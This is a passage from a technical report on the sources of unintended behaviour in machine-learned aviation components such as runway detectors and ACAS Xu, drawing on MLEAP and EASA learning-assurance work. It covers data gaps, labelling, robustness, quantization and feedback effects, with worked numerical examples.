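Several of these entries could change even if the model stayed the same. If the analysts had not thought of runway closures, the first behaviour would be unexpected and the scenario unknown. The lane-marking example has the same weakness. Smith and colleagues call it expected because developers left out a condition that the safety analysis had identified. The last entry is correct only while the display is blank.

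A change in where the aircraft flies can also turn expected performance into unexpected performance. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines a frozen model's probability of failure by how often it meets the inputs that it gets wrong:

Pr(failure) = Σ 1(x) Pr(x)

The sum runs over all inputs x. 1(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right, and Pr(x) is the probability of encountering x. Suppose the detector misses the runway on a tenth of snowy approaches and on one in ten thousand of the others. If one approach in ten thousand is snowy, the overall miss rate is about 0.011%. If an airline then uses the same detector on northern routes, where a fifth of approaches are snowy, the miss rate rises to about 2%, far higher than expected from validation.

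The source of unintended behaviour can be hard to establish even with good measurements. Paul and colleagues examined an existing network that uses camera images to estimate an aircraft's position and heading relative to the runway centre line after touchdown. Its developers trained it on simulated images from mornings, afternoons, overcast days and nights. The network's squared error was 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the other conditions. Night images made up about a quarter of the training set, so a shortage of them does not obviously explain the error. A network trained only on night images did even worse at night, with an error of 21.6. The developers had also reduced every image to 8 by 16 grey values, which may have removed detail that matters in the dark. The error could have come from the data, the image preparation or the training, and these results do not show which.

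### Choosing a remedy

The accurate and erroneous modes need different corrections. If the detector misses pale runways, the developers can add images of pale runways and train it again. If it outlines closed runways, training it on more images labelled the same way would only make it do so more reliably. The developers have to change what counts as a right answer, or have another part of the system indicate that a runway is closed.

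Dividing the behaviours by whether engineers already know about them is more useful for planning tests. Engineers know about the low-sun error, so they can measure it in detail and then retrain the detector or restrict its use. For parallel and pale runways, they first have to find the problem by searching a wider range of airports than they originally considered.

Smith and colleagues argue that prevention during development can largely manage the expected modes. Developers can include known hazardous conditions in the training and validation data, penalise hazardous outputs during training, and test against the safety threshold. Some of this work should also reduce the unexpected modes, because the causes overlap. But Smith and colleagues think that managing the unexpected modes is likely to depend more on detection and recovery in operation. They suggest monitors that check outputs against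 safety limits, mechanisms that disconnect a hazardous component, and a second, differently built component that reveals a problem when its output differs from the first's.

They give reasons for this claim but no experiment. The claim is plausible, because developers cannot write a training requirement for a condition they have not thought of, while a monitor may catch a dangerous output whatever its cause. Paul and colleagues made a similar division when they assessed their runway alignment system. They dealt with foreseeable disturbances of the image by requiring the training data to include all known variations that could affect the output. They could not do the same for a wrong output on a normal image unlike those in training. They consider such an output "acceptable" behaviour for a network and not necessarily a failure, but they still treat it as a failure condition because it could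 steer the aircraft off course. The flight management system, which receives the network's output, has to deal with it.

Detection is harder when the output is accurate. Smith and colleagues propose that engineers show that each accurate output is either harmless or masked by the system once it crosses the safety threshold, and they state the assumption that the system can detect the crossing. A monitor that compares the detector's outline with the camera image would not flag a closed runway that was outlined correctly. It would need separate information, such as a list of closures. Engineers could also use that list to prevent the hazard by blanking the outline of any closed runway, so the expected mode would rely on a check in flight.

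A second sensor or network may miss an error if it shares the first one's weakness. The software company itemis warns that a second camera of the same type only duplicates the first one's performance limit. Paul and colleagues' design has three cameras in different positions, each feeding its own network, and the flight management system must announce a failure when all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles. At night, all three networks would receive dark images. If they shared a weakness on such images, they could agree on the wrong position, and the system would not announce a failure.

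## Sources in the requirements and the data

Paul and colleagues could not tell whether their network's large error at night came from the data, the image preparation or the training, because the effects of all three are mixed together in a finished model. The requirements and the images exist before training begins, so developers can examine them separately. The test score will not reveal every fault in them, because many faults affect the test images in the same way as the training images. Developers therefore need to know what other sign to look for with each source.

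### Intent that nobody wrote down

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that a model can learn from examples where engineers cannot write a full specification. The people who label those examples have to settle every question the written requirement leaves open, perhaps without realising they are making design decisions.

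A requirement to report the runway in view, for example, does not say what to do when three runways are in view. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question in extending LARD, a public collection of images of runways seen from approaching aircraft, to airports with several runways. It defines the intended function as detecting a runway only if the aircraft is inside that runway's approach cone, a set range of positions and angles for landing on it. It puts a runway in a separate category if the aircraft is just outside its cone.

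They then trained one detector to find only the runways inside the cone and another to find both kinds. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and reflect how many runways a detector finds and how accurately it places a box around each.

| Runways labelled in training | Score if only runways inside the cone count | Score if both kinds count |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the cone | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Inside and just outside | 0.63 | 0.69 |

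Each detector scores best under the definition used to train it, so the test cannot show which definition is right. The first detector also found 4,632 of the 8,178 runways just outside the cone, although its training labels included no such runways. Bougacha and colleagues regard this as good generalisation, but it is unintended behaviour under the wording of their intended function. It could cause the display to show a runway that the aircraft is not approaching.

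One sign of missing intent is that people label the same image differently. *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) is the final report of MLEAP, a two-year project that Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). It describes agreement between labellers as the closest available estimate of a task's difficulty, but too indirect to use as a measurement.

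### Conditions missing from the operational design domain

Developers use the operational design domain to decide which images to collect for training and testing. If the domain omits a condition, both sets of images lack it, so the omission does not lower the test score.

The first version of LARD covered only airports with a single runway. Bougacha and colleagues point out that airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic. A detector developed on that version could pass all its tests and then switch between parallel runways when approaching a major airport. Developers could find this gap without running the model, by comparing the domain with records of where aircraft fly.

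A domain can also include a condition that nobody is able to check. Dario and colleagues used the first version of LARD with a domain that required clear daylight, good weather, distinctive markings and a fully visible runway, with the aircraft inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. The records for each image gave the aircraft's position, its attitude and an estimated time of day, but not the weather or lighting. They therefore checked only whether the aircraft was inside the cone. They kept the 7,868 of 12,212 training images (about 64%) that met this condition and discarded the rest as outside the domain.

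### What a coverage figure leaves out

Developers can describe a domain by a list of parameters, which Agogino and colleagues define as variables associated with the model's input space. For the runway detector, the list might be runway surface, wetness, light, visibility, season, distance, approach angle and dirt on the lens. If each of these eight parameters has five possible values, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. Ten images of each combination would add up to almost four million.

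Pairwise coverage requires far fewer images. Every value of each parameter must appear at least once with every value of every other parameter. Eight parameters form 28 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, for a total of 700. One image covers one combination from each pair, or 28 in all, so developers need at least 25 images. However, 25 images are enough only when there are at most six parameters with five values each. For eight parameters, a standard mathematical construction needs 49 images, and better ones need fewer.

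These 49 images contain about 0.013% of all the combinations. They include pale concrete that is wet, pale concrete in low sun and a wet runway in low sun, but perhaps no pale concrete that is both wet and in low sun. If the detector fails only under all three conditions, the tests may miss the failure. The 49 images can cover at most 2,744 (39%) of the 7,000 possible combinations of three values. One image of each pair is also too few to estimate an error rate. If the detector misses one in ten wet runways of pale concrete, it will probably pass a test with one such image.

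Any coverage figure depends on the list of parameters, so it cannot show a gap in a parameter that nobody has listed. In the example, the list omits the number of runways in view, and all the images show just one. Pairwise coverage is 100%. If somebody adds the number of runways as a ninth parameter with five values, the number of pairs of values rises to 900. The same images cover only 740 of them, so coverage drops to 82%. Even a set with all 390,625 combinations of the original eight parameters would cover only 20% of the combinations of all nine. The danger at airports with parallel runways is the same before and after the parameter is added.

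For parameters that are on the list, the MLEAP team tested a method that finds gaps in the data instead of calculating a percentage. It searches for the broadest combinations of parameter values that have fewer examples than a chosen minimum. For instance, a collection may have plenty of wet runways and plenty of pale ones but only twelve that are both. With a minimum of fifty, the search returns "wet and pale" but not narrower combinations such as "wet, pale and in winter". The team tried the method on the Titanic's passenger list, which was small enough to check by hand. The team's report for EASA describes the method as impractical for raw images, so developers would need a record of the conditions in each image.

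### A training objective that departs from the safety need

If the measure of error used in training gives the same value to a harmless error and a dangerous one, training will not favour the harmless one.

Developers commonly judge a detector's box by its overlap with the correct box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Dario and colleagues accept a box if the overlap is at least 0.7, which is stricter than the usual 0.5. If the correct box is 100 pixels high and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too low, the boxes share 90 rows of pixels and together cover 110, so the overlap is 0.82. A box 10 pixels too high gets the same score, and both count as correct.

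The near end of the runway is at the bottom of the box, so a box that is too low makes the near end appear too close. That was the dangerous direction in the earlier example with the 5-metre safety threshold. Developers can look for such a conflict before training by comparing how the objective penalises pairs of errors with different consequences. After training, they can plot the errors by direction instead of averaging them.

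The executive summary of EASA's *MLEAP* project lists unsuitable training objectives among the common mistakes in developing learned models. It also notes that standard measures capture only technical performance, and questions what 95% accuracy means if we don't know how the other 5% of results are distributed.

### Missing and unrepresentative images

Training adjusts a model only to the conditions in its training images. The same weights determine its behaviour in other conditions, but nobody has shaped that behaviour. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Airbus and the University of Toulouse measured how much this can affect a runway detector. They trained a detector on 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports in the United States and tested it on real images from eight others, 200 taken by day and 200 at night. They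 also trained detectors on 10,000 flight simulator images, half of them night scenes. The scores are out of 100.

| Training images | Day score | Night score |
|---|---|---|
| Real, day only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Simulated, day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Real and simulated, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Real and simulated, with an extra training term that makes the model represent both kinds alike | 67.5 | 43.8 |

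The first two detectors perform almost the same by day, so a daytime test would not have revealed how badly the first performs at night. Developers can detect this problem by scoring each condition separately, but only if they have recorded the conditions and have test images of each.

The simulated images clearly helped, but the night images may not account for all of the improvement. The simulated set also added 180 airports, and Chigot and colleagues did not report a night score for any detector trained only on simulated daytime images. Even the best detector scored about 24 points lower at night than by day.

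Simulated images can introduce a gap of their own. Bougacha and colleagues rendered the same approaches using three tools based on satellite imagery and two flight simulators, then trained eleven detectors on different selections of the images. A detector trained only on images from the X-Plane simulator did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on those from the other four tools. The detector trained on all five sources performed best on average. Bougacha and colleagues suggest that the X-Plane detector had overfitted to that simulator's runway models and textures.

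This seems to conflict with the results of Chigot and colleagues, who also used X-Plane. But Bougacha and colleagues compared simulated sources with one another, so their result does not show how a detector trained on X-Plane images would perform on real photographs. Chigot and colleagues' detector trained only on simulated daytime images scored 59.0 on real daytime photographs, slightly above the one trained on real images. They suggest that it benefited from earlier training on a large general collection of photographs. The real images also came from only 19 airports, so they were not a demanding comparison.

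A set of images can also cover every condition but in the wrong proportions. Bougacha and colleagues chose aircraft positions evenly across the allowed range. This provides plenty of examples near the limits, but if aircraft usually fly near the middle, the average score will not predict the error rate in service. The MLEAP report for EASA notes that adding rare cases to make a model more robust also makes the data less representative.

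The MLEAP team measured proportions by dividing a group's share of the data by its share of the population. In a collection of French broadcast recordings, men were 72.75% of the speakers but 48.3% of the population, a ratio of 1.51. For women, the ratio was 0.53. If snowy approaches made up 1% of the detector's images and 4% of an airline's approaches, the ratio would be 0.25. The population figures can be hard to obtain. The team found that a collection of weed photographs covered only 4 of 48 plant families in Europe, but it could not find how many plants of each kind grow there.

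Developers can create a gap when they clean the data. Bougacha and colleagues began with the world's 300 busiest airports and dropped 40 because the satellite pictures were too poor. They also rejected images in which the tools had rendered runway markings badly or not at all. These were sensible decisions, but a similar filter applied to real photographs could remove runways whose paint has worn away. Developers can check for this by searching the discarded images for conditions that are rare in the images they kept.

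### Wrong labels

Chigot and colleagues labelled their real images automatically, using the GPS positions of the aircraft and the runway. They warn that poor calibration and clouds can cause errors. If a cloud hides the runway, the label still gives the runway's position, so training pushes the detector towards reporting a runway in a picture of a cloud.

Bougacha and colleagues started from a public database of runway corners whose positions were usually a few metres out, and sometimes more after maintenance crews had repainted the markings. They considered even the smaller errors enough to make a label unusable. To correct the positions, they rendered each runway end from directly above and trained a separate detector on 500 hand-labelled images to find the stripes painted there. They then calculated the corner coordinates from its output, which produced labels for about 110,000 images.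 Any consistent error in the stripe detector would have affected all of those labels.

Consistent errors are harder to notice than scattered ones. If every label places the near end of the runway 8 metres too close, the detector can learn the same offset. The test labels share it, so the measured error is zero. In the earlier example, an error of this size was hazardous. Developers could find the offset by comparing a sample of the labels with a ground survey.

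Software can help find scattered errors. The MLEAP team tried Cleanlab, a tool that marks a label as suspect when a trained model predicts a different label with high confidence. It reported 120 suspected label errors, 2,602 unusual images and 722 near-duplicates among 60,000 handwritten digits. The results depended heavily on the model. With a classifier that was 97% accurate, the suspected errors included some digits that looked wrongly labelled and others that were ambiguous. With one that was 75% accurate, the tool mostly flagged digits that any person could read. Cleanlab would not find the 8-metre offset, because the predictions of a detector that has learned the offset match the labels.

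### Leakage between training and test images

A test measures generalisation only if the test images are new to the model. Photographs taken a second apart on the same approach are almost identical, and if developers divide their images at random, one may end up in the training set and the other in the test set. The detector can then score well by recognising scenery from its training images, such as a bend in the river beside the runway.

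Dario and colleagues avoided this by dividing their images by runway, with 22 runways for training and five others for validation. Bougacha and colleagues divided theirs by airport, which is safer because two runways at one airport share their surroundings. They also had to be careful because their collection contains up to five renderings of every scene. Developers can check for leakage by repeating the test at airports absent from the training set, where a sharp drop in the score is a sign of it. They can also search for near-duplicates across the training and validation sets.

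Leakage can also happen gradually. If developers use the test results to decide which images to add or remove, the test set begins to influence the model. The MLEAP team advises building a completely new test set in that case.

### Regularities that hold only by chance

A model may rely on any feature that correlates with the right answer in its training images, even one irrelevant to the task. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes an aircraft-detection network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. The network's training images showed the Robinson R66 helicopter, whose rotor mast has a triangular housing much like a cone. This shape had worked as a cue because nothing else in the training images looked like it.

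Such cues are common when the images come from only a few places. Suppose a training set comes from 20 flights, ten with a runway in view and ten without. An irrelevant background feature with an even chance of appearing on each flight has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of matching the presence of a runway on all 20. But a network can respond to many millions of features, so some are likely to match by luck. Taking 300 pictures on each flight would give 6,000 images without reducing this risk much, because pictures from the same flight share the same background. The number of separate places therefore matters more than the number of images. Dario and colleagues had 6,410 training images, but only 22 runways.

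For the runway detector, the cue might be a row of approach lights that appears at every training airport. The test airports may have the same lights, so the detector can still score well. Developers can look for such cues with explainability methods, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the output. They can also edit the image. If the detector misses the runway when they remove the lights, or reports one when they add lights to a picture of a field, it has learned the wrong cue.

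### How well the available tools work

The MLEAP team reviewed more than 80 publications and identified more than 15 factors that affect whether data are complete and representative, ranging from the intended function to how people label the images. No tool the team tested could isolate the effect of even some of these factors. In its summary for EASA, the team calls the results encouraging overall, but describes the information from every method as "fuzzy" and says it needs rigorous expert analysis.

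Some tools failed basic checks. One measure of similarity between two data sets should give 1.0 when the sets are identical. The team applied it to two copies of the same three voice recordings and got 0.85, 0.88 and 0.66 on successive runs. Much of the variation arose because the software that converted the recordings into numbers gave different numbers for the same recording. With different software the result was 0.96, but comparing just three recordings with three others took ten minutes.

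The team also examined an aircraft collision-avoidance system's tables, which should be complete by design. It used principal component analysis, a way of plotting data with many variables in two dimensions, and expected an even cloud of points, but the plot had clear gaps. The gaps probably appeared because most variables in the tables take only a few separate values, but the team could not confirm this and called the result inconclusive. An engineer who did not know the tables might have taken the gaps for missing data.

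The project's summary bases the assessment of data on the operational design domain and the trained model. Developers use the domain to decide what data they need, and the model's errors to find where the data fall short. Those errors can also reveal a parameter that nobody listed. If the detector misses every runway at one airport and none at another, although all the listed parameters are the same, the airports must differ in some other way that matters. But this works only if the images vary in that respect. If every airport in the collection has a single runway, no pattern of errors will suggest that the number of runways matters.

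## Sources in training, implementation and operation

Even with good images and correct labels, a model's behaviour depends on how developers train it, which computer runs it and how the rest of the aircraft uses its output. Tests on stored images can expose some of the resulting problems, but others appear only when the model runs on the onboard hardware or affects the aircraft's flight path.

### Doing well only on familiar data

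Overfitting occurs when a model learns peculiarities of its training data that do not hold elsewhere. Developers can usually detect it because the error on the training images keeps falling while the error on the validation images starts to rise. They can then stop training earlier, use a smaller network or add a penalty for large weights.

A model can pass this check and still fail in new surroundings. The MLEAP team's final report for EASA gives the example of a system that transcribes air traffic controllers' spoken instructions. The team measured its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the sentence. Airbus, which developed the system, wanted a rate of 10% or less. The team compared the system with two publicly available models, A and B, on Airbus's recordings from French airports and on ATCO2, a collection of recordings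 from other airports with other accents.

| Model | Airbus recordings | ATCO2 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus model | 11.43% | 91.05% |
| Model A | 43.70% | 45.54% |
| Model A, after further training on Airbus data | 15.13% | 28.75% |
| Model B | 34.63% | 36.27% |
| Model B, after further training on Airbus data | 14.76% | 29.85% |

The Airbus model had the lowest error on Airbus's recordings, so developers who had only those recordings would have chosen it, even though it had the highest error on the others.

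The MLEAP team attributes the failure to unfamiliar accents, different recording equipment, unknown airport and airline names, and the design of the model. The comparison does not separate these causes. However, the team also tried the Airbus model on simulated exchanges with almost no background noise, spoken with German, Swiss German and Swiss French accents. The error rate was still 88% to 91%, so noise alone cannot explain the failure. Airbus had chosen the model's design for its speed, because the system must keep up with the conversation. Developers who have to meet a timing requirement can therefore end up with a model that generalises less well.

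According to the project's summary for EASA, statistical bounds on the gap between training and service performance were inconclusive for deep networks.

### Disturbed images

A network adds up contributions from thousands of pixels, so tiny changes can accumulate. Suppose a unit multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. If every pixel changes by one brightness level in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by 100. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the sum typically moves by about 1. An attacker can calculate which way to change each pixel to cause harm. Fog and glare do not follow that pattern, but they change neighbouring pixels together, so their effects may cancel less than those of random noise.

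EASA calls this property "stability" for ordinary inputs and "robustness" for adverse ones, while the international standards on AI use "robustness" for both.

The MLEAP team tested robustness on a network that finds dents in photographs of aircraft. Inspectors had photographed some dents in ordinary light and others with an LED lamp. The team altered 522 test images by increasing amounts. On the unaltered images, the network scored about 54 out of 100 for dents in ordinary light and 69 for those lit by the lamp. Blur sharply reduced both scores, although the score for lamp-lit dents levelled off at around 30. Neither score was robust to motion blur or added brightness.

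The steps in the motion-blur test were coarse. The mildest blur smeared the image over 10 pixels, while a typical dent was 40 to 50 pixels wide. The test therefore shows that the network fails under strong blur, but not how much blur it can tolerate.

Dario and colleagues prepared similar tests for runway images. They took 2,212 simulated images of 79 runways that were absent from training and applied brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three strengths. The resulting 33,180 images are for testing monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs. The disturbances did not change the recorded position of the aircraft, so a check that the aircraft is inside the approach cone would not detect any of them. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) focuses on two disturbances that occur in normal flying: camera roll from banking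 or turbulence, and contrast changes from cloud or sun glare.

### High confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier usually converts its scores into percentages that add up to 100. If the scores for "runway" and "no runway" are s and 0, the confidence in a runway is eˢ/(eˢ + 1). Runway scores of 2, 4 and 6 give confidences of 88%, 98% and 99.8%. The percentage depends only on the gap between the scores, so it does not measure how closely the image resembles anything in the training set.

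Glare can raise a network's confidence without adding any information about the runway. In a network that uses ReLU units and has no constant terms, doubling every pixel value doubles every score. If an image had a score of 2, doubling its pixel values would raise the score to 4 and the confidence from 88% to 98%.

Speech-recognition models can produce output with no basis in the input. The MLEAP report for EASA cites research by Koenecke and colleagues (2024), which found that OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper sometimes produced whole phrases that nobody had spoken. In air traffic control, a pilot reading a transcript could mistake an invented instruction for a real one.

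A detector can also miss many objects even when confidence in those it reports is high. The MLEAP team trained a network to find marks left by lightning strikes. In a test with only 13 marks, its precision was 98.9%, meaning almost everything it reported was correct, but it found only five of the marks.

A detector can also produce no output for an unfamiliar image. Chigot and colleagues show a night photograph in which their detector trained on real daytime images missed the runway, while all the detectors trained with simulated night images detected it. A pilot could not distinguish this miss from a correct result when no runway is in view. Checking the confidence of detected runways would not reveal the error either, because the detector found none.

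### Why equally accurate models can differ

Training starts from random weights and usually processes the images in random order, so two runs of the same program on the same images produce different weights. The two runs may still have equal test scores, because many sets of weights can fit the same images.

A detector with only two inputs shows how this happens. Let m be 1 if runway markings are visible and 0 if they are not, and let l record approach lights in the same way. The detector calculates

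score = a·m + b·l

and reports a runway if the score exceeds 0.5. In every training image, the markings and lights are either both visible or both absent. Training adjusts the weights a and b until the score is 1 when both are visible. Since m and l are always equal, each adjustment changes a and b by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value.

| | Starting a, b | Final a, b | Score with both visible | Score with markings only | Score with lights only |
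|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Run 2 | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Both detectors are perfect on any test set that resembles the training images. However, only the detector from run 1 finds the runway when an airport's lights are off, and only the detector from run 2 finds it when snow covers the markings. The developers did not choose either behaviour, and nothing in the training data favours one over the other.

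The MLEAP team saw a large shift of this kind between two versions of its dent detector that used different activation functions, the simple functions that units apply to their sums. The first version scored 52 for dents in ordinary light and 67 for lamp-lit dents, while the second scored 80 and 15. Developers could have seen from the averages, 60 and 47, that the first was better overall, but not that the second was almost unable to find lamp-lit dents.

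In its guidance, EASA also asks developers to examine how much the trained model changes when the training data change. The team removed more and more images from the final stage of the second version's training. Its precision on dents in ordinary light stayed at around 55%, even with more than 60% of the images removed. Its precision on lamp-lit dents started at about 10% and rose considerably once about 70% of the images had been removed. These experiments changed the model's design or its data, so they do not show how much difference the random starting weights alone make.

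Repeating the training can be impractical. The team's graphics processor had too little memory for the large speech models, and the team estimated that one training run on its server's ordinary processors would take 2,000 days. A smaller model took 10 hours to train but got almost every word wrong. To check a manufacturer's result, an authority might need computing facilities comparable to the manufacturer's.

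### Moving the model to the aircraft's computer

Engineers have to convert the trained model into a program for flight hardware, which usually differs from the developers' computers. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, states as a fundamental requirement that this conversion must not invalidate performance guarantees. For the same reason, Agogino and colleagues want evidence of performance during development, after it, and again for the executable version.

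Flight hardware may store weights with fewer digits to save memory and computing time. Suppose a detector multiplies three inputs, all equal to 1, by weights of 0.34, 0.34 and −0.66, and reports a runway if the sum of the results is positive. If engineers round the weights to one decimal place, the sum changes from 0.02 to −0.1, and the detector no longer reports a runway for the same inputs.

| Weights | Sum | Decision |
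|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.34 + 0.34 − 0.66 = 0.02 | Runway |
| Rounded | 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.1 | No runway |

No weight changed by more than 0.04, but all three changes lowered the sum. For an image whose first input is 2, the sum falls from 0.36 to 0.2 and the decision stays the same. Most other decisions also stay the same, so accuracy on a test set may barely fall. Only close decisions change, and these might include images of distant or hazy runways.

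Close decisions are common in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. In the version that the MLEAP team studied, 45 small networks replace a large table. Each network estimates a cost for each of five commands, and the system chooses the command with the lowest cost. The team warns that the costs can be so similar that errors above 0.2% change the command. For example, if the two lowest costs are 1.000 and 1.004, overestimating the first and underestimating the second by 0.21% gives 1.0021 and 1.0019, so the system chooses the wrong command.

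Pruning can remove the units that rare cases depend on. Suppose one unit adds 5 to the score, but only on snow-covered runways, which appear in one image in 10,000. Its average contribution is 0.0005. Another unit adds 0.01 to the score of every image, so its average contribution is 20 times larger. Engineers who prune by average contribution will remove the snow unit first.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because it rounds after each step. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Processors that add many numbers in parallel may add them in different orders, sometimes from one run to the next, so a frozen model gives identical outputs for identical images only if the arithmetic is also fixed.

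Timing errors can arise even when every calculation is right. At 70 metres per second, an image that is 0.3 seconds old shows the runway 21 metres farther away than it now is. Suppose engineers measure this delay on a development computer and set the system to subtract 21 metres from every reported distance. If the delay on the flight computer is only 0.2 seconds, the system should subtract 14 metres, so it places the near end of the runway 7 metres too close. In the earlier example, an error of more than 5 metres in this direction was hazardous, so the faster computer would create a hazard that a test on stored images would not reveal.

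### Errors that repeat

A detector in flight processes a stream of images, and designers may tolerate an error in one frame because the detector will probably be right in the next. That is reasonable only if errors in successive frames are independent.

Suppose the detector misses the runway in 1% of frames, and the display goes blank after ten misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the runway in any given ten frames is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. But if the detector misses pale runways in every frame and nothing else, and 1% of approaches are to pale runways, the miss rate per frame is still 1% but the display goes blank on 1% of approaches.

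Averaging position estimates over several frames reduces random errors but not an error common to every frame. If the errors are random and typically about 10 metres, averaging ten frames reduces the typical error to about 3 metres. If low sun shifts every estimate by 8 metres, the average is also wrong by 8 metres.

Many image collections cannot show how a detector's errors would be grouped during a real approach. Bougacha and colleagues, for example, selected ten random aircraft positions in each of three segments of the approach to each runway. This gives a good variety of views, but not the consecutive frames needed to see how errors are grouped.

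What a backup can do also depends on whether the problem is a random failure or a repeated error. Suppose an aircraft carries two identical detectors that receive the same image.

| Cause | One detector | Both at once |
|---|---|---|
| Random hardware failure | 1 in 10,000 flights | 1 in 100 million flights, if the failures are independent |
| Image that the frozen model gets wrong | 1 in 10,000 approaches | 1 in 10,000 approaches |

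The second detector helps if a chip burns out, but it does not protect against errors in the model, because both detectors run the same one. A model from another training run may disagree with the first on some images, as in the example with markings and lights, but both would still fail on a runway where neither cue was visible.

### Feedback through the aircraft and the crew

The detector's output affects how the aircraft flies, which changes the next image. This feedback can cause unintended behaviour even if every output is correct for its image. Suppose an aircraft is 10 metres to the right of the centre line. At each step, an autopilot moves it sideways by the full offset the detector reports, but each report gives the aircraft's offset at the previous step.

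| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported offset (m) | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Actual offset (m) | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 |

The aircraft weaves from side to side indefinitely. If the autopilot corrects only a quarter of the reported offset each time, the aircraft settles onto the centre line without overshooting. The model is the same in both cases, so nobody could predict the weaving from the model's accuracy alone.

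The MLEAP report for EASA describes a more serious example from an analysis of ACAS Xu by Bak and Tran (2022). One input is the angle to the other aircraft, from −180° to 180°. When the other aircraft passes directly behind, the angle jumps from one end of the range to the other, although the aircraft has hardly moved. In the example, the command switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the two aircraft came dangerously close. The MLEAP team considers the jump a strong candidate for the root cause. Checking single commands might not have revealed the problem, because the danger depended on the sequence of turns.

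Feedback can also carry an aircraft out of the operational design domain. Bougacha and colleagues allow up to 30° of roll at the start of the approach but only 10° in the last 2,500 metres. If an error in the detected runway position makes the pilot bank by 12° there, the next images fall outside the conditions the detector was designed for, which can make another error more likely.

Pilots provide a check on the detector, but not an independent one, because low sun that confuses the camera may also dazzle the pilot. The check is also harder when the detector is reliable. If the detector is wrong on one approach in 10,000 and a pilot flies 300 approaches a year, the pilot will see an error about once in 33 years, too rarely to learn from experience when to distrust it. A wrong outline that stays steady may also look convincing, without the flicker that would attract the pilot's attention.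 A functional hazard assessment that assumes the pilot will notice a wrong outline therefore needs evidence about pilots as well as about the model.

### When the world changes around a frozen model

A frozen model does not adapt when its surroundings change. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) reviews why detectors trained on simulated images often do worse on real ones. It lists differences in the appearance of objects, the environment, the sensor, the background and the arrangement of the scene. The same differences can arise after delivery, for example when a manufacturer fits a new camera, an airline opens a route to a desert airport, or an airport replaces its lights.

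Some changes invalidate an assumption that developers made for convenience. The designers of the ACAS Xu networks assumed that only one other aircraft would be nearby, which becomes less realistic as more drones share the airspace. The networks also learned from exact values in a table, whereas a drone would estimate the other aircraft's position and speed with imperfect sensors. The MLEAP team suggests including these measurement errors in training.

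Other changes remove a condition that helped the network but that nobody specified as a requirement. The first version of the MLEAP dent detector did better on dents lit by a lamp, which the team attributes to the lamp's beam changing shape when it falls on a dent. If inspectors stopped using the lamp, or bought one with a different beam, the network might find fewer dents even though neither the aircraft nor the software had changed.

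A manufacturer can respond by training a replacement on new data. Further training on Airbus recordings clearly helped the public speech models, and it also reduced their errors on the ATCO2 recordings. But a replacement may do worse in conditions that its predecessor handled well. When Chigot and colleagues replaced half of the daytime images in their simulated training set with night images, the score on real daytime photographs fell by about 1.5 points. They report only one score for each detector, so a drop this small could be chance variation between training runs. A manufacturer would have to repeat the old tests as well as run the new ones to find out whether a replacement does worse in the old conditions.

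## What a controlled development process can remove

Retraining the runway detector after each surprise corrects one behaviour at a time, and only after it has appeared. Regulators want developers to prevent errors during development, or at least to catch them soon after they arise. EASA's method is learning assurance, which applies the principles of development assurance to the data and the training.

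EASA breaks learning assurance down into objectives. Each one states something the applicant must show, for example that the labels are accurate enough. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that EASA does not specify the tools or processes, so the applicant mostly chooses how to meet each objective.

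### From a V to a W

Aircraft engineers traditionally draw development as a V. They refine requirements down the left side, from the aircraft to its systems and then to individual items, and test up the right side, from the items to the systems and then the aircraft. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) traces a W-shaped version to a problem with the V in software projects. Testing made up 30% to 40% of the work, but extensive testing could start only when the software was finished. Software engineers therefore added a second V, making a W, so that testing could run alongside development.

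EASA uses the two Vs differently. In the first, developers write requirements, collect data, train the model and check it. In the second, they turn the trained model into a program for the flight computer and check the program. Both take place within the ordinary V, which still covers the rest of the aircraft.

EASA and Daedalean began exploring the idea in a joint project that reported in March 2020. Their example was visual landing guidance, which is similar to the runway detector. EASA sets out a fuller version in the second issue of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). The table applies the main stages to the sources of unintended behaviour described earlier.

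| Stage | Sources it addresses | Evidence | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and operational design domain | Unwritten intent, missing conditions | Reviewed requirements and a list of operating conditions | Conditions that no reviewer thought of |
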